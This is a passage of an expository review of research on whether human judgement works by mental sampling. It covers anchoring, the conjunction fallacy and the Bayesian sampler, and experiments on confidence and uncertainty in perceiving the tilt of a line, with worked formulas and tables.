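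The incentives were also too extreme to test whether people choose the best number of steps. When time was penalized and errors were not, the best number was zero, but people still covered a fifth of the distance. Most theories would predict more effort when accuracy is rewarded. With only two levels of each penalty, the experiments can't distinguish a gradual trade-off from a switch between a fast and a slow way of thinking, as noted in the paper.

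### Deadlines

If anchoring comes from stopping early, a deadline should make it stronger. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 people in total. They found no effect of time in any of the studies and conclude that psychologists should discard the current version of the model. They also doubt that the bus task measures anchoring, because it differs so much from the usual experiments.

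But not all of their own studies are strong tests. Two used unusual response formats to allow faster answers, and anchoring mostly or entirely disappeared, leaving little for a deadline to increase. In another, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a number that was half or twice the true value. Anchoring was very strong, averaging 1,567 km. But the group with a deadline took a median of 124 seconds and mostly finished 12 to 17 rivers, while the other group took 266 seconds for 30. Both groups spent about nine seconds per river, and the group with the deadline did not report feeling more time pressure, so the deadline seems to have made people answer fewer questions without making them think less about each one.

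The remaining study is more informative because it limited the time for each question and found clear anchoring regardless of the limit. But all four studies supplied the anchors, and none rewarded accuracy. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* reports that rewards reduce anchoring on self-generated values more consistently than on supplied ones, and one set of experiments suggests that rewards help only when people know which way to adjust. The chain model is still possible for self-generated values like Earth's year, but no experiment has convincingly shown that people stop closer to such an anchor when they have less time.

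### When a nearby number pushes estimates away

An unfinished chain should end up, on average, between its starting point and the middle of the posterior. If it starts near the middle, the bias should be small but still towards the start. *Perceptual and Cognitive Judgments Show Both Anchoring and Repulsion* (Spicer, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 200 adults, who first judged whether a quantity was above or below a comparison value, then estimated it. Distant comparison values attracted the estimates, but nearby ones repelled them, contrary to this prediction. Both effects appeared in perceptual tasks and in tasks that relied on knowledge, and no leading theory of either effect explained both.

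Sampling can produce repulsion if people base their estimates on the same samples they used for the comparison. Suppose the comparison value is exactly in the middle of a normal posterior, and someone stops sampling as soon as one answer is two samples ahead. If her first two independent samples both fall above the value, she answers "above", and their average is about 0.8 standard deviations too high. If both fall below, it is too low by the same amount. When the comparison value is distant, nearly all samples fall on the same side of it, so this stopping rule barely biases their average, and the influence of the starting point can dominate.

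*The samplr package*, a paper on software for such models, also explains both effects with the Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler, whose draws depend on one another. An unfinished chain may therefore partly explain anchoring, but the simple 2012 model needs at least one more mechanism.

### Evidence from random sequences

The chain model implies that each thought depends on the one before. One way to look for this is to ask people for random examples. In *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people to name random heights of British men or women, once as if all heights were equally likely and once as if each height were as common as it is in real life. Most people's sequences were more bell-shaped in the second case, which is hard to explain if they were only following number habits such as "add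 one".

The heights were not independent. Consecutive heights differed by 10 cm on average, compared with 18 cm when the same answers were shuffled. People also repeated themselves less often than in the shuffled answers (1.5% of the time, against 4.3%) and kept going up or down for longer. In a second experiment, which used syllables people had just learned, they again made small jumps when the syllables were arranged in a row, but not when they were in a grid.

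Small jumps are consistent with a Markov chain, but the other two patterns are evidence against Metropolis–Hastings, the algorithm in the anchoring model. The algorithm repeats its current value whenever it rejects a proposal, so it should produce many repeats. Its direction is also random at each step, so about half of its moves in the middle of the range should reverse the previous move. People reversed direction only 41% of the time when naming heights.

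Castillo and colleagues compared eight models, six of them Markov chains. Plain Metropolis–Hastings did worst of the six overall. The best was a version of Hamiltonian sampling that runs several chains and keeps part of its momentum from one step to the next, so it tends to continue in the same direction. A model based on learned habits did better than all the chains on the row of syllables, where it was the best fit for 19 of 20 people, but did worse on the heights.

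In *Random Generation is What Comes to Mind* (2026), Castillo and his colleagues argue that people's attempts to be random reflect their ordinary thinking. In related conference work, Castillo and Leon Villagra varied how quickly people had to answer and whether they had to be random. In every condition, people needed four to five seconds to produce a sample that was effectively random. This would explain why sequences become less random when people have to produce them faster, since the chain takes fewer steps between answers.

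If ordinary judgements work at the same speed, a decision that takes a few seconds allows about one independent sample. *One and Done?* assumed that considering a hypothesis takes a few hundred milliseconds, but that would then be the time for one step of the chain, not for an independent sample. The speed probably depends on the task, though, since the fitted simulations of a bouncing ball each took well under a fifth of a second.

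Evidence from decisions about money is more mixed. In *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*, about 50 people in each of two experiments spent two minutes imagining outcomes of a pair of gambles before choosing one. In the first experiment, they repeated an outcome 57% of the time, less often than the 63% expected from independent draws. When a gamble had several outcomes, they tended to follow one amount with a similar one. Average autocorrelation did not differ from that of shuffled sequences, perhaps because avoiding repeats and moving to similar amounts have opposite effects on it. However, between 25% and 30% of individual sequences showed significant autocorrelation.

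Burn-in does not easily explain the order of the biases. A chain with a poor starting point should be most biased at the beginning, but the first outcomes people named matched the stated probabilities well. Over the full two minutes, they named rare outcomes too often and common ones not often enough. These gambles supplied no anchor, so the chains may have started in good places. In the second experiment, people also became more willing to take risks after the two minutes of imagining, so the exercise may have changed the thinking it was supposed to reveal. In an earlier study without this exercise, people chose between such gambles in about ten seconds, perhaps using only the first few outcomes that came to mind.

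## Probability judgements that break the rules of probability

Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel end in "ing". The estimates were higher than estimates for seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, although every word in the first group also belongs to the second. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In its best-known form, people rate a combination, such as "bank teller and feminist", as more probable than one of its parts.

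In *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities*, Sanborn and Chater (2016) ask how people's probability judgements can break the rules of probability when Bayesian models successfully describe perception, movement, language and causal learning. They propose that the brain draws samples rather than representing or calculating probabilities, so it has to estimate a probability from samples when someone asks for one.

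Words ending in "ing" come to mind easily, so a person's sample will contain too many of them. But the fallacy can also arise from unbiased samples, because of how people turn a few samples into a numerical estimate.

### From a few samples to a number

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, imagine someone at a village fair who wonders whether she can knock a coconut off its stick. She remembers one throw, and it succeeded. The proportion of successes is 1, but it would be foolish to conclude that she can't miss. She should treat her samples as limited data and combine them with a prior. If S of her N samples are successes and the prior is a symmetric Beta distribution with parameter b, her best answer is

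reported probability = (S + b) / (N + 2b)

With b = 1, this is the calculation that turned seven heads in ten tosses into 8/12. One success in one throw gives 2/3. If the event has probability P in her internal model of the world, her average answer is

(1 − 2d)P + d, where d = b/(N + 2b)

This pulls answers towards 0.5, and the pull is stronger with fewer samples. Zhu and colleagues assume that people draw fewer samples for conjunctions because they have to check each sample for two things. With b = 1, an event of probability 0.10 judged from five samples gets an average answer of 0.214. A conjunction of probability 0.05 judged from two samples gets 0.275, so the less probable event gets the higher average. With five samples for both, the conjunction would get 0.179, which is correctly below 0.214.

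The correction makes answers more accurate on average. If P is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the mean squared error is 1/(6N) for the plain proportion and 1/[6(N + 2)] for the corrected answer. The correction removes two-thirds of the squared error with one sample, 29% with five and 2% with a hundred.

This depends on the prior being roughly right. For the event of probability 0.10, correcting five samples with b = 1 raises the mean squared error from 0.018 to 0.022. To find a realistic prior, Zhu and colleagues looked at how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely" occur in British English and what probabilities people attach to them. The best fit was b = 0.27, which puts most of the weight near 0 and 1. With this prior, the error falls to 0.016.

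The adjustment makes the average answers incoherent, meaning that they break the rules of probability. Suppose the event of probability 0.10 consists of two parts of 0.05 each. With five samples per question and b = 1, the average answers are 0.214 for the whole and 0.179 for each part, so the parts add up to 0.357 instead of 0.214. Plain proportions would add up correctly on average, but any one set of answers usually wouldn't, because each question gets fresh samples. Zhu and colleagues argue that a sampler therefore loses little by giving up coherence on average.

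A better correction, though, is to start consistently from a prior over all four combinations of two events, giving b imaginary samples to each combination and therefore 2b to each single event. A person's average answers would then be coherent, and the arithmetic would be no harder. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that using one correction for everything is more robust because everyday questions are ambiguous. For example, knocking down a coconut might or might not include leaving it intact, so it could be a single event or a conjunction. This is plausible, but it means the model describes a useful shortcut rather than the best use of a few samples.

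### Misread memories or a deliberate correction

Costello and Watts had proposed a simpler explanation in 2014, called probability theory plus noise. In their model, a person recalls instances, mistakes a success for a failure or the reverse with probability d, and then reports the proportion of successes without adjusting it. Her average answer is again (1 − 2d)P + d. To match the worked example, she would have to misread one instance in seven for the single event and one in four for the conjunction. Both models therefore need an extra assumption about conjunctions, and the fallacy is not evidence for one over the other.

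Their predictions differ for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of ice on a frosty day. In the noise model, a person picks out the frosty days among her samples and counts how many were icy, and she can misread both properties. The Bayesian sampler assumes that she imagines only frosty days and corrects the result as usual. According to probability theory,

P(icy | frosty) P(frosty) + P(icy | not frosty) P(not frosty) = P(icy)

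Average answers satisfy this equation under the noise model, because the effects of misreading cancel. Under the Bayesian sampler, when the two events are closely linked, the left side is too large if they are rare and too small if they are common. For example, if ice and frost each had a probability of 0.10 and occurred together with a probability of 0.08, the left side would be about 0.06 too large with five samples and b = 1.

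Zhu and colleagues tested four equations of this type on 59 people, who judged the probability of different kinds of weather on a random day in England. All four equations deviated in the predicted direction for "icy" and "frosty", as did three of the four for "normal" and "typical". The Bayesian sampler best fitted the average answers of 40 people, and the noise model best fitted those of 18. In another experiment, with weakly related pairs such as "cold" and "rainy", the equations didn't distinguish between the models, but the Bayesian sampler fitted 52 of 84 people best.

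The spread of individual answers gave a less clear result. The Bayesian sampler did better when the fit allowed at most 17 samples per answer, but in the experiment with weakly related pairs, the noise model did better once the limit was 24 or more. A noise model in which people imagine only frosty days would predict the same averages as the Bayesian sampler. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people handle conditions than about why their answers shift towards 0.5.

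Sundh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, found a more direct test. It uses the variance of a person's answers when she answers the same question several times. If her average answer is m, the two models predict

noise model: variance = m(1 − m)/N

Bayesian sampler: variance = [m(1 − m) − d(1 − d)]/N

The two models differ most clearly for an event that never happens in the person's internal model. With five samples and d = 1/7, the noise model and the Bayesian sampler both give an average answer of 0.143. In the noise model, the number of misread samples varies, so the answers have a standard deviation of 0.156. In the Bayesian sampler, no sample contains the event, so the answer is always 0.143. Plotting variance against m(1 − m) gives a straight line for both models, but only the Bayesian sampler's line has a negative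 intercept.

Sundh and colleagues fitted this line to the two earlier experiments and two new ones, in which people answered each question three times.

| Experiment | People | Estimated samples per answer | Estimated b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, closely linked pairs | 59 | 2.7 | 0.24 |
| Weather, mostly weaker links | 84 | 6.7 | 0.35 |
| Weather, new pairs | 69 | 3.1 | 0.29 |
| One-off future events | 111 | 6.4 | 0.29 |

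The line started below zero in all four experiments, and the estimates of b are close to the 0.27 from everyday language. This is good evidence for a correction after sampling. Typing slips and misunderstandings add variance, so they would tend to hide the effect rather than create it. But misreading samples doesn't move the line, so people may do that as well as correct for the number of samples. Some models with noise on a logarithmic scale can also produce the pattern. The evidence is also mainly at the group level. Only 76 of the 323 people showed a significant effect individually, which is unsurprising with three answers per question.

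The number of samples is less certain. A previous method gave medians of 10 and 48 for the first two experiments, but in simulations it overestimated the number by about 20 on average, while the new method was off by less than one. Even the new estimates are hard to reconcile with the four to five seconds people seemed to need for each independent sample when naming random items. At that speed, an answer would take about 12 seconds in the first experiment and 30 in the second, but the half-hour sessions left at most 15 seconds per answer in the first and 10 in the second.

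With a smaller b of 0.29, the average answers in the worked example are nearly equal, at 0.142 for the single event and 0.151 for the conjunction. The conjunction still gets the higher answer in about 63% of pairs, the same as with b = 1. In most of these pairs, neither set of samples contains the event, and the correction then gives a higher number to the smaller set.

If small samples cause incoherence, people who draw more should be both more coherent and more accurate. With b = 1, going from five samples to twenty reduces the excess when two parts are added from 0.143 to 0.045, and the typical error from 0.154 to 0.087. Previous studies had found no such link. The University of Warwick's *SAMPLING* project page describes a larger experiment from 2022 in which novices, occasional players and experts judged poker probabilities, along with an equivalent task about drawing from an urn. Coherence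 and accuracy rose together, both between the groups and across individuals. A sampling model reproduced this result as well as the earlier failures to find it. Experts also know more about poker, however, which could improve both without any extra samples. (Language models give incoherent probabilities too.)

### Response times and confidence

The Bayesian sampler doesn't specify how long an answer takes, and it treats samples as independent. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2024) extends it. Suppose 24 dots flash on a screen and someone has to say whether there were more than 25. In the model, a Markov chain moves among possible numbers of dots, taking a random time to produce each sample. Each sample supports one answer, and the chain stops when one answer leads by a set number of samples. Confidence is the share of samples that support the chosen answer,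 corrected by a prior as before.

With a lead of two and b = 1, confidence is 3/4 for a decision after two samples and 6/10 for a decision after eight, with five votes against three. Slower decisions therefore come with lower confidence, as they do in experiments. In a classic alternative, the sequential probability ratio test, people collect sensory evidence until it reaches a fixed strength, so their confidence should be the same however long they take.

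That test also predicts equal response times for right and wrong answers, but people's errors tend to be slow in hard tasks that reward accuracy and fast in easy tasks that reward speed. The new model produces both patterns. Slow errors arise because neighbouring samples are similar, so a chain that starts in a misleading region makes the trial harder, and harder trials are slower and produce more errors. Fast errors arise because the correct answer on the last trial gets an extra vote at the start of the next one. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, making the samples independent eliminated the slow errors, and removing the extra vote eliminated the fast ones.

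The model also explains why people state confidence intervals that are too narrow. With five samples, it uses the second and fourth largest as the ends of a 60% interval. If the samples were independent, that interval would contain only a third of the distribution on average.

The paper lists 22 effects that the model can explain, across probability judgements, estimates, intervals, choices, confidence and response times. This range is unusually broad, but the simulations reproduce only the direction of the effects, not their exact size. Specialised models fit the data closely, but each covers at most three of these six kinds of response. For two of the 22 effects, which concern the wording of questions, the paper gives an explanation but no simulation.

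### Naming examples in the question

People give different probabilities for someone being "a lawyer" and being "a tax, corporate, patent or other type of lawyer", although the two mean the same. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect. Naming typical examples raises the answer, and naming unusual ones lowers it. The Bayesian sampler can't explain this, because its samples are independent and so don't depend on a starting point. It does explain why separate answers for heart attack, cancer and other natural causes add up to more than the answer for natural causes as a whole, since each answer gets its own upward correction.

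In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017) attribute the effect of named examples to a Markov chain that stops before it converges, which may also cause anchoring. The chain starts at the examples named in the question. If they are typical, it starts near other probable members of the category, but if they are unusual, it soon leaves the category.

Suppose the category has a probability of 30% and the influence of the starting point shrinks by 20% with each step. If the chain starts inside the category, an average of 68% of the first five samples belong to it. If an unusual example has already led the chain outside, the average is 14%. Over fifty samples, the averages are 36% and 28%.

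A 2016 version of the paper reports two experiments that produced both effects in the same task by changing only which examples the question named. A later version also tested whether time pressure and mental load change the effects, as expected if they make people stop sampling sooner. Dasgupta and colleagues say the results only partially confirmed this prediction. As with anchoring, the evidence that the starting point matters is much stronger than the evidence that its influence fades with time.

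Approximations other than sampling could produce similar mistakes. Sanborn and Chater (2017) concede in *The sampling brain* that the conjunction fallacy and unpacking effects might come from fitting a single peak to a posterior that has several, as a variational method would. A sampler stuck at one peak makes much the same errors. But a fitted distribution would give the same answer every time unless something else added noise, so the variation in people's answers is some evidence for sampling.

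Dasgupta (2019), in the thesis *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, examines amortised inference as another source of bias. A system with limited capacity that has learned from many past problems will do well on familiar problems but may treat an unusual one too much like them. Such errors should depend on which problems a person has practised.

People may also save effort by reusing samples from one question to the next. Reuse makes the conjunction fallacy harder to explain, because no set of samples can contain more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Reusing samples should be easiest when people choose the more probable description directly, yet the fallacy is often more common then than when they estimate each probability. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only a summary of earlier samples, so they have to draw new ones for each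 description.

### Belief as a propensity to sample

If the brain stores no probabilities, it's unclear what a degree of belief is. The philosopher Frank Ramsey described it as the extent to which someone is prepared to act on the belief. In *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, Icard proposes that a person's degree of belief in an event is the tendency of their internal model to produce that event when it generates samples.

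His example is a small neural network that generates imaginary rooms. It has five nodes, for a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink, and ten connection weights, one for each pair of nodes. It uses Gibbs sampling, updating one node at a time. To generate rooms with a window and a lamp, the network keeps those two nodes on and updates the rest. In the long run, 81% of these rooms have a chair, compared with 24% of rooms with a stove and a sink.

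The ten weights determine the probabilities of all 32 possible rooms and 80 conditional probabilities. Forty objects would give over a trillion possible rooms but need only 780 pairwise weights. This answers the objection that a mind couldn't store enough probabilities to be Bayesian, at least where pairwise connections are sufficient.

Sampling also helps answer the objection that nobody's beliefs are precise to several decimal places. The network's propensity to imagine a chair has an exact value, about 0.81, but its owner can only estimate it from samples, and would need about 1,500 independent ones for a typical error of 0.01. Her answers can be incoherent even though the long-run propensities are coherent, so a conjunction fallacy doesn't prove that her underlying beliefs break the rules of probability.

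Icard doesn't apply the proposal to every belief. For example, someone may be confident that P and NP differ (an open question about which problems computers can solve quickly) because experts think so, without imagining more scenarios in which the two differ than in which they are equal.

Someone also has to specify, as Icard notes, how many updates the network makes before its state counts as a sample. If it stops early, the frequencies it produces depend on its starting state. Beliefs defined by the long-run frequencies are coherent, but the person may never think for long enough to act on those frequencies. The short-run frequencies are closer to what guides her behaviour, but they change with the wording of the question and the time she has to answer.

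## Judging the tilt of a line: whether time brings evidence or samples

People judge the tilt of a line more accurately after seeing it for an eighth of a second than after seeing it for a twentieth. The usual explanation is that a longer look provides more evidence, but drawing more samples from a static posterior would also reduce the average error. Lengyel and colleagues therefore looked for another measure that could distinguish the two explanations, and tested it on five people.

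### Evidence that adds up to a boundary

The best-known version of the evidence account is the drift-diffusion model. In a typical experiment, someone watches a cloud of dots, some of which move together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and says which way they are going. In the model, she keeps a running total of noisy readings, one per time step, with an average of Kc and a variance of 1. Here c is the share of dots moving together and K is her sensitivity. If the dots are moving right, she is correct when the total reaches a boundary at B before it reaches −B:

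probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2KcB))

average number of steps = (B / Kc) tanh(KcB)

If K = 0.4 and B = 20, she is right 74% of the time when 6.4% of the dots move together, and takes about 370 steps. When 12.8% move together, she is right 89% of the time and takes about 300 steps. She could also reach 89% on the harder display by doubling her boundary, but would then need about 1,200 steps. The model therefore explains why hard decisions are slow and how people trade speed for accuracy.

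A good fit to these formulas doesn't prove that the brain has a boundary. Esmaily, Moran and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential sampling without comparison to boundary through model-free reinforcement learning*, simulated a learner that chooses at each step between "left", "right" and "wait". It gains 20 points for a correct answer, loses 50 for a wrong one and loses 1 each time it waits. The learner isn't given a boundary, but after training its accuracy and response times are close to those the formulas predict.

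Moving dots keep providing new evidence, and people can use it. In *Continuous Evolution of Statistical Estimators for Optimal Decision-Making* (2012), people estimated the average of a changing display by giving roughly equal weight to everything they had seen. A still line doesn't change, but the brain's response to it is noisy, so each moment could supply a new reading of it. *Information Foraging for Perceptual Decisions* (2016) describes how such noise averages out over time, making estimates more precise. The evidence account can therefore apply to a still picture too, at least until further readings stop helping.

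### Why the error curve can't decide

Suppose the posterior after a single reading of the line has variance v. If the observer computes the posterior exactly, her average squared error is also v. After n independent readings, both are v/n.

A sampler's posterior stays fixed at variance v. The posterior mean misses the true tilt by a squared error of v on average, because the evidence is limited, and the average of k samples misses the posterior mean by a further v/k. The two errors are independent, so they add:

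average squared error = v + v/k = v(1 + 1/k)

In practice, the curves can't be told apart by their limits, although the first falls towards zero and the second towards v. When people report their answers, an unsteady hand adds a squared error h that doesn't shrink with time. The evidence curve then becomes v/n + h, which is identical to the second curve if h equals v.

### The correlation between error and uncertainty

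Lengyel and colleagues therefore also asked people how uncertain they were on each trial, and looked at how well their reports predicted their errors. Suppose four trials in five are easy, with a posterior variance of 16 (a standard deviation of 4°), and the fifth is hard, with a variance of 96 (about 10°). Across trials, the posterior variance has a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 32. Its squared coefficient of variation (its variance across trials divided by its squared mean) is therefore 1.

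An observer with exact posteriors reports 16 on easy trials and 96 on hard ones. Her reports can't predict her errors perfectly, because the errors are partly random. Her error is above 4° on about 32% of easy trials and below 4° on about 32% of hard ones. If she could predict the error on a particular trial, including its direction, she would subtract it from her answer.

To calculate the correlation, write the squared error on a trial as vz², where z is a standard normal number. Let m be the mean of v across trials and s² its variance. Since z² averages 1, the covariance between vz² and v is s². Since z⁴ averages 3, the variance of vz² is 3(m² + s²) − m², or 3s² + 2m². The correlation is therefore

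s² / √[s² (3s² + 2m²)] = 1 / √(3 + 2m²/s²)

In the example, m and s are equal and the correlation is 1/√5, or about 0.45. With a normal posterior, the correlation can't exceed 0.58, however much the trials differ. It is zero if every trial is equally hard, so the experiment has to mix easy and hard trials.

More readings don't change this. They divide the posterior variance on every trial by n, and so m and s too, which leaves their ratio and the correlation the same. With hand noise, the correlation falls as readings are added, because the noise stays the same size while the rest of the error shrinks, so a growing share of the error is unrelated to how hard the line was to see.

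A sampler has to estimate the posterior variance from its samples as well as the mean. On a hard trial, the first two samples may happen to fall close together, and the observer will then report far too little uncertainty. More samples make such accidents rarer, so her reports become better predictors of her errors. For a normal posterior with m = s, the correlation after k samples is

0.45 / √(1 + 4/(k − 1))

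The table uses the same mix of easy and hard trials and adds 2° of hand noise to the evidence account.

| Readings or samples | Typical error, evidence | Correlation, evidence | Typical error, sampling | Correlation, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5° | 0.40 | 6.9° | 0.20 |
| 5 | 3.2° | 0.35 | 6.2° | 0.32 |
| 10 | 2.7° | 0.28 | 5.9° | 0.37 |
| 20 | 2.4° | 0.19 | 5.8° | 0.41 |
| 100 | 2.1° | 0.05 | 5.7° | 0.44 |

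Increasing the number of samples from five to twenty lowers the sampler's typical error by only 6% but raises its correlation by 29%. A correlation that keeps rising after the errors seem to have levelled off would therefore be a sign of sampling.

This pattern depends on the shape of the posterior. If the posterior has heavier tails than a normal curve (an excess kurtosis of 3, as in a double exponential distribution), the sampler's correlation falls from 0.25 with two samples to 0.22 with about five, then rises towards 0.30. It is higher with two samples than with five because a single stray sample both pulls the estimate away from the truth and increases the reported uncertainty.

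But heavy tails also change the correlation predicted if time brings evidence. Lengyel and colleagues describe that correlation as flat or falling, which is right for a normal posterior. With heavier tails, their formula gives a rise from 0.30 after one reading towards 0.45, because the posterior becomes more normal as readings accumulate. About two-thirds of that rise comes in the first five readings, while errors are still falling steeply. Whether a rise is evidence for sampling therefore depends on when it happens.

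### One pen stroke per judgement

The experiment needed an error and an uncertainty from the same moment of perception. If people had given an estimate first and then thought about how sure they were, the second answer might have reflected later processing. Lengyel and colleagues solved this by having people draw a single line on a tablet. Its angle was their estimate of the tilt, and its length was their uncertainty, with longer lines meaning less certainty. (The opposite rule would have made the angles of uncertain answers harder to measure, because short strokes have less precise angles.)

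On each trial, one to six short lines appeared around a circle, at random angles and with contrasts from 10% to 100%. They stayed on the screen for one of nine durations between 50 and 600 milliseconds. A pattern of random noise then replaced them, and a small red circle marked the position of the line to report. Until then people didn't know which line mattered, so they had to keep track of all of them. Varying the contrast and the number of lines provided the mix of easy and hard trials that the test requires.

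A score gave people a reason to report their uncertainty honestly. It was the logarithm of the probability that their answer, treated as a bell curve with the drawn angle at its centre, gave to the true tilt. If someone's errors have variance v and she reports a variance of w, her average score on an ordinary normal curve is, apart from a constant,

−½ log w − v/(2w)

This is highest when w = v, so she loses points by either exaggerating or understating her confidence. People saw their average score after every ten trials.

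Five people each completed three or four sessions of 900 trials. Their strokes were nearly straight and took about 450 milliseconds, which suggests that they were not working out the length separately. All five tended to make larger errors when they reported more uncertainty. This relationship was about the same for faint and bright lines and for small and large displays, as it should be if people were using one internal scale of uncertainty.

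### A late rise in the correlation

Errors and reported uncertainty both fell until the lines had been on the screen for about 133 milliseconds, then stayed level. The correlation between them fell to its lowest values at 167 to 200 milliseconds, then rose until it levelled off at 300 to 400. The correlation should have kept falling on the evidence account, with hand noise stopping the errors from falling further. Lengyel and colleagues conclude that people were spending most of the time sampling.

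The late rise is good evidence against the simplest evidence model, but it comes from a small experiment. One of the five participants knew its purpose, although that person performed no differently from the others. Each person contributed only 300 to 400 trials per duration, so chance alone would move the average correlation at any one duration by at least 0.02. The rise after 133 milliseconds was statistically significant (p < 0.04). Directly comparing the lowest part of the curve with the plateau gave p < 0.0014, but this probably overstates the evidence because the shape of the curve determined which durations went into each group.

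They also roughly estimate that samples might arrive as fast as one every couple of milliseconds, much faster than the fitted simulations of a bouncing ball, which took at least 46 milliseconds each. Neurons also seem too slow for that rate. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (2016) predicts one independent sample every few tens or hundreds of milliseconds, but adds that the rate could be higher if many neurons code for the same variable, because one pattern of activity could then contain several samples.

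The formula for a normal posterior also suggests a slower rate. At one sample every 2 milliseconds, the observer would have 100 samples by 200 milliseconds and 200 by 400. In the example above, this would raise the correlation by only 1%, too little to detect with five participants. At one sample every 40 milliseconds, she would go from five samples to ten in that time. The correlation would rise from 0.32 to 0.37, while her typical error would fall by only 4% and so would look level. In the heavy-tailed example, the correlation is lowest at about five samples, which again suggests about one sample every 40 milliseconds. A different mix of easy and hard trials would change these figures, but sampling can explain the curve without implausibly fast neurons.

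Even if the brain was refining an approximate posterior, it may not have been sampling. Belief propagation, which repeatedly passes messages about probabilities between variables, also improves an approximation step by step. So does expectation propagation, a related method for fitting a distribution. Lengyel and colleagues left open whether these methods would produce a similar curve.

The experiment also controlled only how long people saw the lines, not how long they thought about them. The noise pattern was meant to interrupt processing, but people may have gone on sampling from memory until they answered. In that case, they could have drawn many more samples from a 50-millisecond display than its duration suggests.

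### When the observer has to learn how noisy the evidence is

The same group later ran more experiments and became less sure that the task could separate the two accounts. Koblinger, one of the 2015 authors, calls the earlier data preliminary in the doctoral thesis *In search of uncertainty* (2024) and compares a wider range of models. The most important change is that the evidence gatherer must now work out from the scatter of the readings how reliable each one is, just as a sampler estimates the posterior variance from its samples. The 2015 calculation assumed that she already knew this.

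This removes much of the difference. If the readings are normal and she estimates their variance from the scatter alone, her correlation follows exactly the formula given above for the sampler, with n readings in place of k samples. In that case, a rising correlation alone is not evidence for sampling.

The errors still help to distinguish the two explanations, because going from five readings to ten lowers the typical error by 29%, apart from hand noise, while going from five samples to ten lowers it by 4%. If the correlation rises while errors stay level, sampling is therefore the easier explanation, provided that people keep collecting readings for as long as the line is visible. They may stop sooner, as observers in drift-diffusion models do once they have enough. An early analysis of the line data favoured the sampling model, but Koblinger reports that the advantage shrank once the models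 allowed people to stop early, and reaches no definite conclusion.

In the thesis, six people did the same pen-stroke task with lines and another six did it with Gabor patches (blurred patches of stripes). The thesis excludes two people from the second group because their reported certainty was almost unrelated to their errors. This is a reasonable way to check that people were following the instructions, but it means the results describe only people who could judge their own accuracy. Errors again levelled off at about 133 milliseconds in both experiments.

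To measure how well people judged their accuracy, the later work plots average accuracy against average certainty for each kind of display. On a suitable scale, a slope of 45° means the two match perfectly. In *Approximate Bayesian computation with a complex internal model naturally combines probabilistic inference*, Koblinger and Fiser (2025) found that the match improved significantly with viewing time for the patches (p = 0.0015) but not for the lines (p = 0.24). The thesis gives p = 0.053 for what appears to be the same comparison with lines, so the result may depend on details of the analysis.

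With lines, the match was already good at the shortest duration, 50 milliseconds. A pure sampler with one sample would do badly there, because one sample contains no information about spread. People may have had several samples by then, or they may have used shortcuts. A faint line among five others is obviously harder to judge than a bright line alone, so someone can report more uncertainty for it without consulting a posterior. Koblinger and Fiser favour a mixture, in which people rely on such cues at first and increasingly on samples as these accumulate.

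Shortcuts can't be the whole explanation. Among displays with the same contrast, number of items and duration, people were more accurate when they said they were more certain. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, their more certain answers averaged 0.96 for lines and 0.77 for patches, compared with 0.86 and 0.57 for the less certain ones. These figures exclude blank positions and answers given with no certainty. People therefore knew something about the quality of a particular look that they couldn't have inferred from the display. One possible reason, proposed in the conference abstract *Confidence in perceptual estimates reveals that sensory noise is doubly stochastic*, is that the amount of noise in perception itself varies and people's confidence reflects this.

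Sometimes the red circle marked a position where there had been no visible line. The longer the display lasted, the less certain people became about these positions, though they became more certain about visible lines. This fits sampling if people start from a general expectation about how clear things are and lose certainty as they gather samples scattered over every angle. It also fits evidence gathering, since people may wonder after a glimpse whether they missed a line, while a longer look shows them that nothing was there.

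Evidence models can also explain why confidence becomes more accurate with time in other tasks. *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* (2025) modelled 15 patients' decisions about the direction of motion. For 13 of them, a model in which evidence continued to accumulate after the choice fitted better than one in which it stopped. The fitted models read out confidence about 0.3 seconds after the choice on average. Patients with later readouts had confidence ratings that better distinguished right from wrong answers (a correlation of 0.73). Showing that confidence becomes more accurate with time is therefore not enough to establish sampling.

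### Errors that arise during inference

Sampling also predicts that people will answer the same problem inconsistently, as they did in the probability experiments, even when they perceive it clearly each time. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, found that most of this inconsistency arises when people combine the evidence. Psychologists have often blamed it instead on noisy senses or on randomness in choosing a response.

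Participants saw a sequence of 2 to 16 striped patterns, about three a second, and decided which of two or three "decks" they had come from. Each deck produced patterns at many angles but favoured one. The best strategy is to work out how strongly each pattern supports each deck and add up the results. Participants became more accurate with longer sequences, as this strategy does, but remained well below its accuracy.

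Variability in people's choices grew steadily with the number of patterns. Randomness in the final choice would not explain this growth, because it happens once per trial and should add the same amount of variability to short and long sequences. Blurred perception could explain it, but only if people had trouble telling apart angles that differed by about 20°. In a second experiment, people judged only the last pattern on some trials, and they could distinguish angles that differed by about 2.4°. Errors in interpreting and adding up the evidence accounted for about 90% of the shortfall.

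A third experiment showed every sequence twice. Someone with a fixed bias, such as giving too much weight to recent patterns, should make the same mistake both times. Such biases explained about a third of the shortfall. The rest was random and, with two decks, amounted to losing about 30% of the information in each pattern. Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart later found a similar gap in another task (*Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*). People were right 77% of the time, while optimal inference, allowing for visual errors, would have been right 87% of the time.

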